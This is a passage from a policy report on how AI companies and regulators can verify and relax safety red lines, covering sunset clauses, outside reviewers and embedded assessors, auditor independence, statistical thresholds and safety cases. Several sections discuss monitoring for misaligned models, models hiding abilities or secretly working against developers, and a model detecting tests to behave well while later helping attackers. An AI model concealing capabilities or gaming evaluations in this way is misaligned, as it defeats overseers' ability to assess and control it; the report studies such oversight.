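The main objection to a sunset clause is that it can end a rule on a set date regardless of the evidence. The American weapons ban expired while its evaluators were still waiting for an answer. A company that dislikes a temporary restriction on AI can likewise lobby to delay renewal until the restriction expires, even if nobody has shown that the danger has passed. Permanent restrictions have the opposite problem, because they can outlast the danger that justified them.

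Underhill and Ayres describe a "conditional sunset", under which a law expires on a set date unless an evaluation finds that it works. In one form, a good result only allows legislators to renew the law, and they can still let it expire by doing nothing. In the other, a good result keeps the law in force automatically. This protects the law from deadlock but gives a lot of power to whoever does the evaluation.

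Congress did something similar when it voted in December 2010 to end the ban on openly gay people serving in the military. The ban would end only after a Pentagon review and after the president, the defence secretary and the country's top military officer had certified that the change was consistent with military readiness. All three certified this in July 2011, and the ban ended 60 days later. They all belonged to an administration that wanted the repeal, so their certification was a weak external check, but the law stated in advance what had to happen and who had to sign.

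For the agents on the electricity grid, a conditional sunset might read:

> Until 31 December 2027, nobody may let an AI agent change grid settings without human approval. By 1 October 2027, the energy regulator must publish the results of a trial that compares agents with human operators in simulated control rooms. If the trial rules out agents causing over 10 percent more blackouts than human operators, the ban ends on 31 December. If it does not, or if there is no result, the ban continues for one more year and the regulator must repeat the trial. After that year, the ban ends unless the legislature votes to keep it.

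A missing result extends the ban rather than ending it, so companies have a reason to supply their models for testing instead of withholding them. But people who oppose the agents on other grounds might try to obstruct the trial to prolong the ban, so the ban can be extended without a vote only once.

The date also has to allow enough time to answer the question. A trial in simulated control rooms might take nine months, but finding out whether human operators lose their skills after years of relying on agents would take longer. Legislators who care about skill loss need a later date or a second question. Otherwise they will repeat the mistake of 1994 and set a deadline that falls before the answer is known.

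When a restriction rests on values, a scheduled review has no suitable question to answer. For example, the EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated areas of life. If the ban had an expiry date, people who think this is wrong in itself would have to win the same vote every few years, with nothing new for either side to consider.

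## Who can check whether a condition has been met?

If a ban ends when a trial succeeds, somebody has to decide whether the trial succeeded. Somebody also has to decide whether the conditions in triggers and competitor clauses have been met, and the people who might do this see very different amounts of evidence. A member of the public sees only what a company publishes. A reviewer may read the company's confidential report, and an assessor working in its offices may question the people who wrote it. A regulator can demand documents the company would rather not share.

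### Scoring companies from public documents

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

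The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document showing that the company had kept this part of its promise. The company may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report publicly. A high score is also weak evidence. The researchers relied on the companies' own statements and excluded leaks and press reports, so a company could have earned a point by describing a programme that barely existed.

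Scores like these, and the Future of Life Institute's grades, therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. They are still useful for checking promises to publish a document, since anyone can see whether it exists. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

### Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company chooses the reviewers for a full external review of a Risk Report after consulting its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors may not be relatives, partners or housemates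 of anyone who works at Anthropic.

Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments should cover the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the public redactions are reasonable. Reviewers may criticise the company freely, provided they don't reveal confidential information.

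However, Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the review. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before the board receives it, and the reviewers may get it up to a week after that. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to change anything if the reviewers disagree.

Anthropic must hold a full review only in the narrow circumstances described earlier. It says there are no well-established organisations for this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that promising to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

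### METR's October review

Anthropic had not declared the automated-research threshold crossed when it issued its August 2026 report, so its policy did not require a full review. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that, as of July, the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

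Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with eight narrower claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Two others are that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic already knows about. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

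Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. Anyone who used this review to relax a red line would therefore need a new review for each more capable model.

The reviewers were much less impressed by the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. In Mayo's terms, Anthropic had reached a conclusion that was probably true without testing it severely.

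The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake.

METR had made similar criticisms before. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misalignment was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It had noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that reviewers of an unreleased model don't have. In May, METR went further and said that Anthropic's February report on automated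 research did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Who controls what a reviewer publishes?

A company that shares confidential material usually wants some control over what the reviewer publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. That assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

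A company's veto over publication makes the published reviews less informative, even if the company never uses it. Readers can't tell whether favourable reviews mean that the models are safe or that the company suppressed unfavourable ones. METR helps by stating the terms at the top of each review, so readers at least know whether the company could have interfered.

Some secrecy is justified. If Anthropic was right that the evidence it redacted from METR's November assessment could help rivals, publishing that evidence might have increased the danger METR was assessing. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence.

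Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's own independence rules exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share a building.

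METR's criticisms in May and October are evidence against the idea that METR tells Anthropic what Anthropic wants to hear. Gyges is right about authority, though, because METR can publish a criticism but can't make Anthropic act on it. It would also be hard to find reviewers who understand frontier training and have no friends at the companies that do it.

Reviewing several companies at once can reduce any single company's influence over the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a refusal by any one of them to take part would have been easy to notice.

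### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

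| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
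| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment is intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Assessors on site can look for evidence that a company left out of its report. Between them, these four will see unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and transcripts of earlier tests. They could find, for example, that a monitor had repeatedly missed the same kind of misbehaviour.

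OpenAI decides how much Transluce's assessors can examine. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access and will publish its requests and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but Transluce can tell readers if these meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report.

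Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction for red lines that apply before release, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at a Critical threshold. An assessor working under these terms could discover that OpenAI had broken that promise and be allowed to tell the committee but not the public.

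Apollo can publish something based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

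OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually restrict moves between an assessor and the company it assesses. But an assessor can have a conflict without anyone changing jobs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may be entirely independent, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might pay billions for it.

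Critics say the programme is much narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, which accepted the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has therefore not yet delivered what Altman promised, although these assessors will see far more than most outsiders have.

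Publication may also come too late to affect a decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but if assessors find that a model has crossed a threshold, the company could release the model before the finding is published. A trigger that depends on an outside assessment should require the company to wait for the result.

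### What Gujarat learned about auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

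They worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the experimenters made three changes at the start:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, which they called back-checks.

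In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The back-checks put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant's pollution was within the limit.

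Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Because the experimenters made several changes together, they could not show how much each one contributed.

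The parallel with AI is imperfect because Transluce and METR don't take payment for these assessments, which removes one of the incentives that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. But an AI company can still choose a more agreeable assessor next time, and an organisation that depends on access to frontier models could suffer as much from losing that access as from losing a fee. So it would help if someone other than the company chose the assessor, even when the assessor is unpaid.

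Assigning auditors at random requires a large pool of qualified auditors, and AI has only a handful. An independent body funded by a levy on developers could choose the auditor instead. The levy could be higher for larger developers, since Anthropic and others want to spare small companies unnecessary costs.

Back-checks also work less well when there are few audits. Suppose a second team repeats one audit in ten, chosen at random. If an auditor falsifies 20 audits, there is an 88 percent chance that the team repeats at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰), but if the auditor falsifies three, the chance is only 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). An AI assessor may do only a few large assessments a year, so the second team would have to repeat part of every one. It could rerun a random sample of hacking tasks on the same version of the model. It could not rerun METR's judgement that a risk is low, which is another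 reason to base a trigger on a measurement where possible.

Companies on the stock market also choose and pay their own auditors, but even if their accounts are mostly reliable, the same arrangement may work less well for AI. Financial auditors follow detailed standards, and investors can sue them. In 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts, the US Congress also created a board to inspect auditors' work. AI auditors don't yet have comparable standards or inspectors.

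### The White House deadline

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, will soon create more work for AI auditors. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

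The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards for those controls are due. An auditor hired in December can examine how a company works, but can't yet say whether its controls meet the minimum. If each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, it will be in much the same position as a Gujarat plant under the old system. OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill commitments it made under the Accord, and Mowshowitz considers that claim plausible.

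It will be easy to check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor. To judge whether the auditors are useful, outsiders will also need to know who chose them, who pays them, what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish an unfavourable conclusion.

### What a regulator can demand

A regulator can check without the company's consent. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to its source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. From August 2026, it can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

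The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two exceptions. The first is for models similar to, or safer than, a model already shown to be safe enough. The second is for developers who searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

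The second exception is a practical response to the shortage of experts, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to look hard for one. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping its own list of available evaluators and allowing the exception only when nobody on the list could do the work.

California's SB 53 relies more on reporting. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but doesn't require an independent audit. The state can compare what a company says with what it promised, but may not learn that the company has misreported its evidence unless someone tells it.

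Legal powers also don't ensure that a regulator will act in time. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Those supervisors had far more authority than METR has at Anthropic, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had seen many of the problems and failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

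A regulator can't rescue a badly written threshold either, because it has to interpret the same vague wording as everyone else.

### Staff who report a breach

Employees may know about breaches that no assessor would think to look for. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if a report concerns that officer, a board member must also be able to receive it. The board gets quarterly updates. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But if a report turns out to be correct and serious, the company says only that it "may" tell the public.

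California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The law protects the people most likely to see the evidence, but not others who might come across it, such as an engineer on an unrelated team.

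Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of relying on companies to police themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a side in this dispute. But any employee thinking of reporting a problem will notice that colleagues were fired, whatever the official reasons.

Outside assessors could give staff another way to raise concerns, but OpenAI's current terms make this difficult. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This protects confidential information, but it also means the employee can't tell Apollo that it is looking in the wrong place without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI could let staff report anonymously to the Safety and Security Committee, which could pass relevant reports to the assessors.

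### Giving each condition a checker

A company can reduce its dependence on trusted insiders by writing more of its conditions around public facts. The invented company from the start of this report, for example, tied its promise about network-breaking models to published outside tests. Parts of that promise still need different checkers:

| What somebody has to check | Who could check it |
|---|---|
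| The company has published a test report less than six months old | Anyone |
| The report's conclusion follows from the evidence, including the redacted parts | A reviewer with the full report |
| The laboratory tested the same model that customers are using | An assessor with access to the company's systems |
| No customer has secret early access | An assessor who can see usage records, or a regulator who can demand them |
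| The laboratory reported its results honestly | A second laboratory that repeats a random sample of the tests |

The company could name these checkers in the commitment and say what happens if it refuses them access. The simplest rule would treat a refusal like an unfinished test, and the company would have to assume the model has crossed the threshold. It could still protect a trade secret by delaying the release.

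## How much evidence should it take to relax a red line?

A reviewer can establish whether a company has met its condition for relaxing a red line, but somebody first has to decide how demanding the condition should be. One way is to compare costs. Relaxing a restriction makes sense when the expected harm of doing so is smaller than the cost of keeping it:

p × H < C

Here p is the probability that relaxing the line will lead, within a year, to a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. H is the damage the catastrophe would do. C is the value society loses because of the restriction over the same year, for example from medical research that people could have done with the model. Dividing both sides by H gives the highest acceptable probability, C ÷ H.

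Suppose a restriction costs $100 million a year and the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, one of the levels Karnofsky used in his search for tripwires. The company should keep the restriction until p is below 0.1 percent. If the damage would be $10 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.001 percent.

The table shows how much evidence this takes for someone who initially thinks p is 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9). It assumes that each test misses one in 20 of the models that would cause the catastrophe and never raises a false alarm, so a clean result divides the odds by 20.

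| Possible damage | Relax if p is below | Evidence must divide the odds by | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | 11 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 111 | 2 |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | 1,111 | 3 |
| $10 trillion | 0.001% | 11,111 | 4 |

The last column's figure of four tests assumes that the tests have unrelated blind spots. If one dangerous model in 100 can fool every test, clean results can never cut the odds that a model is dangerous by more than a factor of 100, however many there are. Tests alone could then never justify relaxing a red line against $100 billion of damage.

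People will also disagree about H and C. A company bears much of the cost of a restriction, but it can't lose more than it owns. If it could lose at most $5 billion in the catastrophe and used that figure for H, it would accept a 2 percent risk, 20 times what the public should accept.

The cost of a restriction can include added danger as well as lost benefits. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other AI. If holding back a model raised the yearly chance of some other $100 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points, C would double to $200 million and the acceptable probability would rise to 0.2 percent. Pachocki adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. A company that relies on this argument should publish its estimate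 of the added danger.

The formula doesn't help someone who considers human extinction infinitely bad, because no probability above zero would be low enough. That person's red line is unconditional, and they should say so.

### No failures in 30,000 attempts

If ten serious attackers a year would try to misuse the model, each attacker's chance of success must be below about 1 in 10,000 to keep the yearly risk below 0.1 percent. Testers could look for evidence of this by attacking the model many times and seeing whether every attempt fails.

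If each attempt has a probability q of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. The testers want the value of q at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ 3/n. The testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. Another paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends that surgeons use it before concluding that an operation is safe because no patient has been harmed yet. Showing that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the testers need about 47,000 attempts in total, with no other successes.

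O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains that the rule requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. AI tests often lack independence and a constant probability. For example, testers might produce 30,000 prompts by rewording each of 300 ideas 100 times. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they have run only 300 independent trials, which support a rate below 1 in 100.

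Attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, software that sends 10,000 different prompts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Once a successful prompt is posted online, anyone can use it. Testers should therefore count an attacker's whole campaign as one trial. If a campaign lasts 40 hours, running 30,000 campaigns would take 600 people a full year. At $200 an hour, this would cost $240 million, more than the restriction costs in two years.

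Even passing all 30,000 trials wouldn't be enough if the model could detect the tests, because it could behave well in them and still help the first real attacker.

The rule can also require too much evidence. Nobody needs 30,000 trials to conclude that a spelling checker can't break into a hospital's network, because people already know what spelling checkers do. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people should include such knowledge in their estimates. They warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in a decision formula, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for someone deciding on their own behalf. But a company with a model to sell may sincerely hold a very favourable estimate, so its public commitments should rely on upper limits wherever a test can provide them. The company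 should put any other knowledge it uses in writing, where critics can dispute it.

### What a safety case adds

When nobody can run enough trials, a company can use a safety case to divide the question into parts that it can test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about use in a particular context, so a case that a model is safe for a hospital's security staff doesn't show that it is safe for everyone.

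Suppose a cyberattacker needs three things to go right:

| What the attacker needs | Highest acceptable chance | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps despite its safeguards | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| The company's monitors don't notice | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| The target's own defences fail | 1 in 5 | 15 |

Multiplying the three chances gives 1 in 10,000, the same rate as before, from 375 trials instead of 30,000. This estimate is somewhat cautious, since *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism.

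The saving depends on the argument that connects the three figures. People who can get past the safeguards are probably also better at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss half of these people rather than one in 20, the overall chance is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. To measure how many they miss, testers would have to try the monitors against people who had already beaten the safeguards. A safety case at least puts in writing the assumption that the safeguards and monitors fail independently, so a reviewer can find it.

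OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. The investigations are especially useful for deciding whether to relax a red line, because an incident can show that a company's claim was false. If a company claims that its monitors miss one attack in 20 and they miss three in a row, it should withdraw the claim until it can explain the misses.

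OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to unfamiliar situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. AI developers therefore can't predict how their next model will behave the way an engineer who has tested a wing can calculate how it will behave in a storm. This means a safety case can justify relaxing a red line only for the model it covers.

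A company may also choose claims that lead to the conclusion it wants. For each claim, it should therefore state a result that would make it withdraw that claim.

### Consensus and public support

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

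The Statement doesn't name anyone to measure either. Whoever surveyed scientists would have to decide whether 80 percent agreement is broad enough and whether to count researchers at AI companies, who know the most and stand to gain. The wording is also stricter than it may appear, because scientists must agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely. A company with an excellent safety case couldn't meet the condition if scientists expected a careless rival to build superintelligence too.

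Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64 percent of people agreed with the Statement's position and 5 percent supported the status quo. If the organisers think 64 percent shows public backing for a ban, they could accept 64 percent support for lifting the ban as enough to lift it. They would still have to decide whether to poll one country or many.

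Supporters can reply that the Statement was never meant as a draft law. Its organisers wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a precise percentage would have given some of those people a reason not to sign. Having two conditions also makes sense. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists loss of freedom and dignity among its concerns, along with possible extinction. Scientists might settle whether people can control superintelligence, but they can't decide for everyone else whether it is compatible with human dignity.

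The main objection is that a ban might prevent the research needed to lift it. Pachocki says progress on alignment has usually depended on progress in AI generally. For example, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. The Statement's supporters can answer that the ban would apply only to superintelligence, which leaves researchers free to study weaker systems. How much they could learn depends on where superintelligence begins. The Statement's preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but gives no test for this.

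The Statement is incomplete as a revision condition. Its supporters could fix much of this by naming a panel, perhaps chosen by national scientific academies, and specifying the share of the panel's votes required in each of two ballots a year apart.

### OpenAI's movable limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits are meant to keep people in control while AI continues to improve, and they could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

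For a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each of the N tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually came next. They then calculate

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, where lower is better. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent to more than 45 percent.

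A week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's scores, even though the scores help OpenAI's competitors. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning.

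OpenAI's proposal is the start of a good revision condition because it ties the next step to a specific kind of progress. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

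OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. When critics found problems with perplexity as a measure, OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the measure was easy to adjust. That reply is fair for a first draft, but the rule is not yet specific enough for anyone to break it or satisfy its condition.

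*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raises one of those problems, which is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum of −ln pᵢ is 90 for both. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 scores 0.69 and appears to have entered Pachocki's window. Testers could fix this by dividing the sum by the number of characters instead.

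A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress, most of it from later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models (95 percent interval 35 to 75). If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is uncertain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is worth tracking, and Cotra calls it a natural measure for such limits.

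A better measure would not settle when to raise the limit either. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, evidence that a model is aligned would not be enough. They also say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which is partly a question of values.

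Anthropic announced a simpler rule the same day. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. An assessor with access to the company's records could check this by comparing dates. But the wait ends whatever Anthropic has learned, so the rule gives the company time to find problems without requiring evidence that there are none.

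### A commitment written out in full

Companies' safety policies generally say that developers may update them as they learn more about the risks, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes. The invented company that promised not to release a network-breaking model could instead state what it would have to learn:

> This commitment covers any model that can take control of a computer network like a mid-sized hospital's without human help. Before each release, and every six months afterwards, an outside laboratory will have the model attack 60 unpublished replica networks with its safeguards off. The laboratory must first show that its method exposes at least 19 in 20 models trained to hide this ability. We will treat the model as covered unless it fails on all 60 networks and the laboratory finishes on time. If it is covered, nobody outside the company except testers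 may use it or have its weights, staff may use it only on computers without internet access, and we will withdraw it within seven days if it is already on sale. We may offer it to 200 vetted security teams after 60 outside attackers, working separately for 40 hours each, have all failed to get past its safeguards. We may offer it to everyone after six months without misuse if 300 new attackers have also failed, our monitors have caught all 60 staged attacks by people who had beaten the safeguards, and an outside reviewer finds that our safety case supports a yearly risk of catastrophe below 0.1 percent. Lost sales and rivals' releases are not grounds for relaxing these restrictions. If anyone uses the model to take over a network without permission, or the laboratory confirms a published way around its safeguards, we will restore the original restrictions within seven days and must then meet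 the conditions for relaxing them again with new attackers. The reviewer will publish a review of this commitment by 1 December 2027. If the review is late, the commitment stays in force and we will release no new models until it appears. An independent body will choose the reviewer and pay it from a fund we cannot withhold. The reviewer will see all the evidence and may publish without our approval, but must keep details of unfixed security flaws private. We will wait for its findings before relaxing anything. We will publish every departure from these terms within five working days, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it, and will announce any change to the terms as a withdrawal of this commitment, 60 days in advance.

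| Clause | Reason for the choice | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A laboratory can build a replica network and see who controls it | It leaves out a model that needs a little human help, which could be almost as dangerous |
| Trigger | Sixty clean attacks support a success rate below about 5 percent, and an unfinished test can't clear the model | Real hospitals may have weaknesses that the replicas lack |
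| Response | Customers can see whether the company has withdrawn the model | The company still has the model, so somebody could steal it |
| Relaxing condition | Wider access requires stronger evidence | Nobody knows how many serious attackers there will be |
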